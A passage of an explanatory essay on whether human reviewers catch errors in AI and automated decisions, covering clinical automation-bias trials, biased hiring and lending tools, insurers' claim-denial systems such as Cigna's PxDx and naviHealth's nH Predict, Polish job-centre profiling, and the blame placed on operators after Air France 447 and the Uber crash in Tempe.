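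As the AI got worse, participants' confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent led people to question themselves when they disagreed with the AI. This was reasonable from a participant's point of view, because if a colleague who is right 96 per cent of the time contradicts a doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time, the colleague is usually right. The participants' mistake was to keep relying on the advertised accuracy after the evidence contradicted it.

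The experiment took place in a quiet room with no patients, no medical histories and nobody at risk. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed, although the steady first answers suggest it wasn't the main cause. Real malfunctions are often subtler than being wrong ten times out of ten, and a doctor who sees one patient with a murmur a week has less chance of spotting a pattern. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that the provider or hospital may be better placed to notice malfunctions because it can compare thousands of cases.

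### Persuasive advice from language models

The software that marks a scan or classifies a heartbeat gives a short answer, while a chatbot also gives reasons and can be fluent when it is wrong. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers had deliberately inserted serious errors in three of the six cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

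*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 and 76.1 per cent of cases respectively. Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70 per cent of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. If the scores cover all six patients, the effect in the three cases with flawed advice was probably larger than these averages suggest.

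The trial compared doctors who received good advice with doctors who received partly bad advice, but no group worked without the chatbot. It therefore shows that doctors fail to filter out errors, but not that they would have done better without the chatbot. The trial used GPT-4o, which was already old by 2026, but the model's age matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and measured how doctors responded. Still, newer models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to spot than those the researchers wrote.

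*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, in which 72 doctors with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light that combined the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Doctors can evidently catch more errors when a warning shows them where to look. But this warning came from other AI systems, so it will fail whenever those systems make the same mistake.

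Explanations seem to help less. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 per cent. When the AI also explained its predictions, accuracy was 63.9 per cent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Training in the subject itself offers more protection. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, who used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. A persuasive explanation made laypeople more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker in people with clinical training, but it didn't disappear. Patients therefore have a reason to want a doctor to review a chatbot's advice, even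 if the doctor is fallible.

Doctors also reject good advice. In a 2024 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning compared with conventional resources. Yet the model performed well by itself, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes in its review of such trials.

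*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* offers the explanation that doctors often dismiss accurate recommendations that contradict their first impression and accept inaccurate ones that agree with it. A reviewer with this habit introduces errors by overturning correct outputs, and misses the AI's errors when she would have made them herself.

A later trial did find a modest improvement from GPT-4 when doctors received patient information in stages, and other work suggests larger benefits when doctors learn how to use AI or work with it more collaboratively. But the doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on using AI and still followed planted errors. Training may help people benefit from good advice without making them much better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

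### Experience with the task and experience with the AI

If reviewers differ in how well they catch errors, a hospital might choose its most experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, summarises the best-known evidence on whether experience helps, a 2023 experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each one, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

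The last column of the table shows the break-even calculation for these results. The calculation assumes that the AI would make 300 errors per 1,000 cases without review, the same 30 per cent error rate as in the suggestions for the last 40 mammograms.

| Radiologist's experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Errors per 1,000 cases after review |
|---|---|---|---|
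| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 383 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 357 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 287 |

The most experienced radiologists corrected more than twice the share of wrong suggestions that the least experienced did, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. Only they would have been more accurate than the AI, and only slightly, because each of the three groups also got nearly a fifth of the cases wrong when the suggestion was right. These figures exaggerate the danger to patients, since a radiologist who chooses the neighbouring category hasn't necessarily missed a cancer. Radiologists might also behave differently with an AI that is wrong much less often.

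AI can also help inexperienced readers. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of software that looks for collapsed lungs, cites research from Taiwan in which the most junior readers improved most with AI. Taken with the mammogram experiment, this suggests that inexperienced readers gain most when the AI is right and lose most when it is wrong. Senior doctors can benefit too. In the collapsed-lung study itself, emergency specialists' results in subtle cases rose by 42.6 percentage points with AI.

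Experience with the task therefore helps a reviewer catch errors, but experience with the AI may make them harder to catch. Spatola reports that in his own research, people came to rely more over time on AI tools that gave direct answers without helping them think the problem through. When such a tool later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. A radiologist who has worked with good software for three years may know mammograms better than when she started, but be worse at noticing when the software fails.

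Automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much, explains only some of the errors reviewers make. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians used AI to look for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI's help. A warning against trusting the software too much would not have prevented the rest.

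### Discrimination that no single file reveals

Lawmakers also expect reviewers to stop AI from discriminating. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this. In it, 1,411 bank employees and human resources staff in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

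Participants were equally likely to follow the generic AI and the fair AI, and Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI led to decisions with less gender bias, but EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the study, reports that it didn't remove the bias. Participants' own prejudices still affected their choices.

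The participants weren't especially deferential to the AI. In a conference summary, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI in 55 per cent of cases, and some of them would presumably have made the same choice without it. An earlier account by EU Policy Lab (2024) even said they had largely ignored the AI's advice. Participants often used their own judgement, but in doing so they did not distinguish fair advice from unfair advice.

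The break-even inequality shows why that kind of independence does so little to reduce errors. If a reviewer overrules right and wrong outputs at the same rate, *c* equals *f*, and her review reduces errors only if *e* is greater than one half, meaning the AI is wrong more often than it is right. The experiment shows that a high override rate is not evidence of effective oversight. It doesn't prove that these reviewers overruled right and wrong outputs at the same rate, because it compared two systems and did not measure *c* and *f* for individual recommendations.

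Another hiring experiment suggests that reviewers struggle to catch discrimination because the AI's bias influences their own judgment. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study that asked people to choose three out of five candidates for interview. Four of the five were equally well qualified, and details such as their names indicated their race. Participants first chose without AI and later saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, and their choices came to mirror the AI's bias.

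A participant who accepted a biased recommendation still chose qualified people, and nothing in any candidate's file was wrong. The bias was in which candidates were favored over many choices. A bank clerk reviewing loan refusals faces the same difficulty. She may have good grounds for each refusal but no way of knowing that the software refuses women more often than men with the same income, because that pattern is visible only across the whole set of decisions.

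Reviewers may also put other priorities before fairness. In interviews after the European experiment, participants said they put their company's interests first, according to the European Commission's summary. A recruiter who notices a bias but thinks her employer wants a particular sort of candidate may not correct it. The summary calls for guidance on when to override the AI.

### Why child-welfare screeners did better

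The most hopeful evidence comes from a real workplace, the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. After each call, a screener decides whether the county should investigate the family. The county gave its screeners a program that scores the risk to the child, and for a time a technical fault made it display wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines whether the screeners noticed the errors.

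The screeners often caught the program's mistakes. Their decisions changed after the county introduced it, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score misstated the risk than when it was correct, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The participants in the European experiment failed to make this distinction.

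The screeners' information and experience probably explain much of the difference. Unlike the program, they had heard the caller describe what was happening. They could look up the family's history themselves, so a low score for a household with several earlier reports would have looked odd. Many had also handled enough calls to sense which families were in danger before they saw a score. The participants in the heartbeat experiment had only the recording, the patient's age group and sex, and the stethoscope's position, so they had nothing else to check the AI against when it contradicted them.

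This study is also limited because it observed a fault after the event instead of assigning wrong scores at random. Some screeners still followed wrong scores. It is also hard to tell whether a particular override was right, because nobody knows what would have happened to the child if the screener had decided differently. The study found that people can recognise a machine's errors under favourable conditions, which doesn't imply that they will do so in every role an organisation gives them.

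Independent information also changed surgeons' judgments. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases. The surgeons then saw answers written by experts and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57 per cent of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.59 per cent the other way. They had accepted plausible but faulty reasoning until they could compare it with the experts' answers.

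A radiologist who can check a woman's earlier scans, or a note about a lump, is in a similar position to the screeners, while one who sees only the image and the software's result is closer to the doctors listening to heartbeats.

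## How does approval become a rubber stamp at work?

The doctors, recruiters and bank employees in these experiments were at least trying to judge the cases. At work, competent people sometimes approve cases without trying to judge them, often because of how their employer has organised the job. They may have too little time, or targets that reward agreeing with the software. They may also see only what the software shows them, or face more personal risk if they disagree with it than if they agree.

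### One hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, built a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to find claims it could refuse to pay. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna listed the tests and procedures it accepted for certain illnesses. Software compared claims with the list, turned down those that didn't match and sent the refusals to Cigna's doctors to sign. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A fixed list is much simpler than AI, but it puts the doctors in the same position as people who review an AI's decisions.

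In two months of 2022, these doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed. Another told the reporters that signing 50 refusals took ten seconds. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, which is nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months.

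Cigna's savings depended on its doctors' speed, so it couldn't simply have told them to slow down. Former executives said that refusing a claim the ordinary way, with a review by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. For small claims, it had been cheaper to pay. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list and estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Reviewing those claims the ordinary way would apparently have cost Cigna more than paying them.

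Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings with the correct diagnosis codes. It added that these reviews happen after treatment, so a refusal leaves the patient with a bill but doesn't stop her care. The company declined to answer more detailed questions. A former executive found its explanation odd, because Cigna had been paying these claims before PxDx existed.

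Alan Muney, the doctor who led the work on PxDx, offered a better defence. He said the list identified claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse. If that were always true, a doctor who opened the file would have nothing to add.

But the list could be wrong about a particular patient. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed his physician's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he would probably have needed a test to document. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. We can't tell from one case how often the list was wrong, and Cigna was unlikely to find out from its customers because it expected only 5 per cent of them to appeal.

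### Targets that reward agreement

A reviewer with plenty of time may still approve automatically if her employer judges her by how closely she follows the software. The best-known example is naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group that manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the US public insurance for older people. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing her with about six million others in a database.

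The news site STAT obtained documents about how naviHealth used these estimates, and an article in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, describes them. In 2022, naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3 per cent of the number of days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1 per cent. Staff who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager told STAT that naviHealth had fired her for missing it and falling behind on paperwork.

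The summary of STAT's series published by the Online Journalism Awards describes the 1 per cent as an overall target, so it did not necessarily bind every patient's stay, but it still left very little room for judgement. If a case manager has 20 patients and nH Predict estimates a 17-day stay for each, the total is 340 days. A 3 per cent target would let her exceed that total by about ten days, enough for one patient with an infection to stay an extra week. A 1 per cent target would allow just over three days, so she would have to send other patients home early to give that patient the extra week.

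UnitedHealth says that the nH Predict software doesn't decide anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but can't refuse it. Only the medical directors, about 122 physicians, can refuse it, and the company maintains that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. KFF Health News' earlier article *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* quotes a naviHealth spokesperson as saying that the predictions "are estimates only".

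Even if this account is accurate, the estimates could still influence who loses coverage. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay. If a coordinator schedules the review for the day the software expects the patient to leave, the question of stopping payment comes up that day. A coordinator who has used up her spare days then has a reason to refer the patient to a medical director, when she might otherwise have approved another week. The physician makes the final decision, but the target has affected which cases he reviews and when.

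There is also some evidence that the physicians themselves relied on the estimates. STAT's reporters, Ross and Herman, told AHCJ, an association of US health journalists, that naviHealth's physicians deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that patients needed more time. They also found records in which a medical director cited nH Predict's estimate of 16.6 days in asserting that a woman no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer was another company that had hired naviHealth. The physician might have reached the same conclusion without the estimate, but it would be odd to cite it as a reason if physicians decide without relying on the software.

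Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the contract claims continue. The remaining dispute is largely about whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and medical directors (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also disclose whether the designers of the nH Predict software meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The court cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the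 software. The increase is what we would expect if staff were following the algorithm, but conscientious physicians applying a stricter policy could also have caused it.

The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Elkins (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

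### A score the clerk could not take apart

Screeners on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County could look up a family's history when a score seemed odd. Clerks in Polish job centres had much less information. According to GISWatch, these centres used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8 and calculated the profile from those scores.

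The interview questions sounded open but had fixed answers. In one example from HIIG, a German institute for internet research, the clerk had to choose a person's main obstacle to returning to work from 22 options. The software put 65 per cent of people in the second profile and 33 per cent in the third, where people had less chance of getting help. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be put in the third profile, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

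Clerks could change a profile but rarely did. They had met the person, so they knew things that the software had no record of. But *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that officials kept the scoring rules secret, which made it hard to show that a result was mistaken. For example, a man might be unable to work afternoons because he looks after his mother, but his neighbour has just offered to help. The clerk picks the nearest of the 22 answers, and the software puts him in the third profile. She may suspect that this is wrong, but without the scoring rules she can't tell how much his answer about his mother affected the result.

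Admiration for the system probably doesn't explain the clerks' reluctance. In the government's own evaluation, which AlgorithmWatch cites, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent thought the system should change. These were the job centres' views, and individual clerks may have disagreed with their managers, but automation bias is a poor explanation for deference to software that so many offices disliked.

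*How context matters* (2025), a study of the same software, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology shape how well caseworkers oversee a system. Earlier research had concentrated on people's cognitive limitations, which also matter. A training course on automation bias would address only a small part of the problem. Clerks would also need to know how the scores work and have their managers' support when departing from them.

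### Why agreeing is safer

A clerk who accepts the software's profile of a man can blame the software if he complains. If she changes the profile, the decision is hers, and her supervisor may ask why she gave him help that the software would have denied. She may therefore accept the profile even when she thinks it is probably wrong.

Suppose that wrongly agreeing with the software would cost her *A*, in criticism or damage to her career, and that wrongly disagreeing would cost her *D*. If she thinks the chance that the software is wrong is *s*, she expects to lose *s* × *A* by agreeing and (1 − *s*) × *D* by disagreeing. Looking only after herself, she disagrees when

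*s* > *D* / (*A* + *D*)

If wrongly overriding the software is as bad for her as wrongly approving its decision, she overrides it whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overriding is nine times as bad for her, she has to be more than 90 per cent sure that the software is wrong before she overrides it. It would then be rational for her to approve a decision that she thought had an 80 per cent chance of being wrong. More training might make her estimate of *s* more accurate, but it wouldn't lower the threshold.

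NaviHealth's reported target was harsher than this because it penalised departures from the estimate even when they were correct. A case manager who was certain that a patient needed another week still moved away from her target by approving it, so knowing that the software was wrong didn't make it safe to disagree.

Many clerks and nurses will take some risk to disagree with the AI out of concern for someone they have met. Employers can also make disagreeing easier or harder. In Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides and still caught many errors, so having to justify a disagreement doesn't always prevent it. The effect probably depends on whether the supervisor treats the request as ordinary work or as a sign of trouble.

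### Job applicants whom nobody reads

Hiring managers face a similar imbalance. If a manager advances a weak candidate whom the software ranked low, her colleagues will notice at the interview, but if she rejects a strong one because of a low score, nobody at the company will find out. She therefore has little reason to read the applications at the bottom of the ranking.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found signs of rubber-stamping when it spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its report *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, concludes that many employers who use automated recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions. Most of them believed their tools only supported decisions, because managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates themselves.

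The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the regulator often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. It gives the example of a tool that labels candidates green, amber or red. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, considers some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, she has rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections, and the law treats those as solely automated decisions.

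The same manager can thus make a real decision about one applicant and rubber-stamp the next. If a company shows a regulator how carefully she weighed the successful candidates' answers, the regulator still learns nothing about how she decided on the people she rejected, who have the most reason to complain. California's law on health insurers, by contrast, specifically requires a professional to review denials.

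The number of applications makes it hard to treat every applicant alike. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Reading each for three minutes would take one person 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. Employers buy these tools to avoid that work, and the ICO noticed that efficiency conflicted most with proper review when they were rejecting people. Some don't review rejections at all. In a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, which sells background checks, 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely.

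Many employers assumed that a human was already deciding, so they hadn't introduced the safeguards required for automated decisions. The ICO found that many had ordinary procedures for challenging a rejection, but candidates who don't know the decision was automated may see little point in using them.

The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO neither audited them nor studied what happened to their applicants, so it can't say how many rejections went unreviewed or how many of those were mistaken. Companies that volunteer to discuss their hiring with a regulator may be more confident in their methods than most, so practice elsewhere could be worse. The ICO wants employers either to apply the safeguards for automated decisions or to have someone meaningfully review every candidate. It doesn't count helping to design the scoring as review, because staff did that long before anyone applied.

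### What a low override rate can mean

It is tempting to identify rubber-stamping by counting how often reviewers disagree with the software. But a reviewer may rarely disagree because the software is rarely wrong. Using the earlier symbols, where the AI gets a fraction *e* of cases wrong and the reviewer overturns a fraction *c* of its errors and *f* of its correct outputs, her override rate is

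*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Three very different reviewers can therefore have the same override rate. The figures in the table are invented and based on the assumption that every overturned error becomes a correct decision.

| Reviewer | AI error rate | Errors she overturns | Correct outputs she overturns | Override rate | Errors left per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every case well | 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% | 0 |
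| Signs nearly everything | 20% | 5% | 0% | 1% | 190 |
| Overturns cases at random | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 20 |

A 1 per cent override rate is ideal for the first reviewer but alarming for the second. Telling them apart requires independent evidence of how often the software is wrong. A company that simply ordered its staff to disagree more often might turn the first reviewer into someone like the third.

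Accuracy doesn't convincingly explain the low number of overrides in the Polish case. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the software didn't meet basic methodological standards. Its data on unemployed people were unreliable, and its designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analyses. Clerks who judged each case independently would presumably have found plenty to correct.

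The "90 per cent error rate" that press reports often give for nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs' complaint, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. The complaint bases the figure on refusals that patients successfully appealed, and alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If that means one refusal in 500, the figure is based on only two in every 1,000 refusals. Patients with strong cases are probably the most likely to appeal, and an insurer may sometimes give in because fighting costs more than paying. The figure therefore isn't the software's error rate, but it is a good reason to investigate the refusals that weren't appealed.

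Signing a decision without checking it isn't a review, even when the software is accurate. If the PxDx list had been right about all 300,000 claims, a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each without opening the files still would not have judged any of them. Patients would have lost nothing in that case, but Cigna's correct results would have come from the work of the people who wrote the list.

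## Does human approval make responsibility clearer or spread it thinner?

One objection to human approval is that it lets everyone involved blame someone else. When Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's blood test, the doctor who signed the refusal could blame the list used to reject the claim, and the people who wrote the list could blame the doctor for signing. Another objection is that human approval leaves a single person, usually the one nearest the harm, to take all the blame.

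These objections are compatible because they apply at different times. Before anything goes wrong, everyone involved can rely on the others to prevent it. Afterwards, people look for someone to blame, and the person who approved the decision is the easiest to find.

### Many hands

The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Several of them may partly meet the conditions for responsibility, unlike in a responsibility gap. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes one of her examples, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. A software error led it to give massive overdoses in six known accidents, but so many programmers and executives had worked on it that individual responsibility was hard to determine.

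A human reviewer adds a check, but her presence can also make others less careful. Suppose a provider's software misses 5 per cent of tumours and a careful radiologist catches nine in ten of those. Together they miss 5 tumours in every 1,000. The provider then reasons that a doctor will check the scans anyway and adjusts the software to raise fewer false alarms, which doubles the number of tumours it misses. The radiologist hears that the software passed its tests, reads faster and catches only half of what it misses. Together they now miss 50 in every 1,000. Each took less care because of the other, and each can reasonably say that the other should have caught the tumours.

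The organisation that uses the software can also change how it describes the software's role. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives the example of Austria's public employment service, which uses an algorithm to inform decisions about what help jobseekers get. The service promotes the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics point out its limits, the service calls its output only a "second opinion" that a person must review. If a jobseeker gets too little help, the service may then say that an adviser decided, and the adviser may say that the algorithm put the jobseeker in the wrong group.

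### Who feels responsible

If approval spreads responsibility thinner, people who can do little except approve should feel less responsible for the result. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather. They then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions.

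An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. They could also reject every action, but that didn't solve the drone's problem. In the last video, the drone crashed whatever they did. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

Faas and colleagues found that participants with one available action felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else did. They also felt they had known less and had contributed less to the outcome. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly.

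The responsibility these participants no longer felt did not pass to the developer, whose responsibility all four groups rated similarly. It is unclear whether any of it passed to the AI. Faas and colleagues state in their abstract that ratings of the AI didn't change, but in their results they report a significant difference between participants with one action and those with six. The developer's rating still fits the first objection, because people who only approve feel less responsible and don't seem to hold the developer any more responsible.

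Participants with one action also made the best decisions, because the AI had left them only the right one. They were the only group that did significantly better than the people who could choose freely. The only design that made the drone safer therefore gave the human the least to do, and Faas and colleagues ask whether requiring human oversight makes sense in such a case.

The people who had a choice may have felt more responsible than they should have. None of the six actions could have saved the drone in the last video. If participants were thinking of that crash when they answered, some of them accepted responsibility for something they couldn't have prevented, because the screen had offered them alternatives. An employer could get the same effect by giving a reviewer options that don't affect the outcome. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

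The experiment's conditions differed from those in a clinic or a bank. Its participants were not professionals, had seconds to decide and faced no consequences. The AI removed some of their options, whereas most reviewers see a recommendation and can reject it. The questionnaire also left out the overseer's employer, which often has the most control over the overseer's work. Reviewers who feel less responsible may check less carefully, but the study doesn't show this because it measured feelings of responsibility, not how carefully people checked.

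### The nearest operator

Elish's moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology at the operator's expense, whereas the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She developed the idea from accidents in which the operators had some control, but much less than the public assumed.

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and two fairly junior pilots had to fly the plane by hand. One of them raised the nose and the plane stalled, and he needed to lower the nose to recover.

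The cockpit's design made the mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. When the nose rose too far, the computer classified its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of causes, including the plane's feedback to the crew and the crew's training. American news reports focused on the pilots. In one typical report, CNN didn't mention until the second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

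The pilots did make a fatal mistake, and Elish thinks they should have had the knowledge and the time to correct it. But she objects that the rules leave nobody else to blame. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, an autopilot that hands a confusing emergency to pilots who rarely fly by hand has not failed, so the pilots are blamed. US regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation. The World Medical Association's policy puts doctors in much the same position. Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer, but argues that responsibility stayed with the pilot while much of the control moved elsewhere.

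Operators don't always take the blame. When the Therac-25 gave an overdose, its display indicated that it had delivered no dose, so the technician couldn't have known about the overdose. The press reported the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A New York Times headline blamed a "Computer Mistake". Elish infers that blame tends to fall on the operator straight after a widely reported accident. It also matters whether the operator had some chance to prevent the harm. A handful of well-known accidents can't show how often operators are blamed, but a reviewer is easy to blame by this standard, because preventing harm is her job.

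### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. Elish recounts that the local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the driver.

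The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took 20 months to complete its inquiry. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the driver's distraction as the probable cause. An attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time. But the investigators also found that Uber had removed or weakened nearly everything else that might have saved her:

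- The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross away from a crossing.
- When the software calculated, 1.2 seconds before the impact, that a crash was imminent, it didn't brake hard. Uber had programmed it to make an emergency stop only if that would prevent a crash, not if it would merely soften one, and to leave such cases to the driver.
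- Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Simulations by Volvo, which made the car, suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.
- About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019).
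- Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely reviewed the videos. It had caught 18 operators breaking its rules on phones in less than a year, yet investigators found no sign that anybody had checked this driver's recordings.

The driver had completed the same trip 73 times without a crash. The NTSB calls her lapse typical of "automation complacency", which means monitoring a system less closely because it rarely fails. People become worse at noticing a system's failures as the system improves. Uber could therefore have expected some of its drivers to stop paying attention, and it had no adequate plan for when they did.

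The legal consequences were much less evenly spread than the causes.

| Party | What the NTSB found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | She looked at her phone for about a third of the trip | Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | It assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers poorly and did too little about complacency | Arizona suspended its tests, and it settled privately with Herzberg's relatives. A prosecutor concluded in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable |

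The prosecutor reached that conclusion about Uber eight months before the NTSB published its findings. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

The Tempe crash doesn't fit Elish's idea perfectly, and Elish wrote about it before the investigation was complete. A moral crumple zone is someone with limited control, but this driver could probably have saved Herzberg by watching the road, and she knew that Uber banned phones. She deserved blame, but if there was an injustice, it was that only she faced criminal charges when the company had made her mistake more likely and more deadly.

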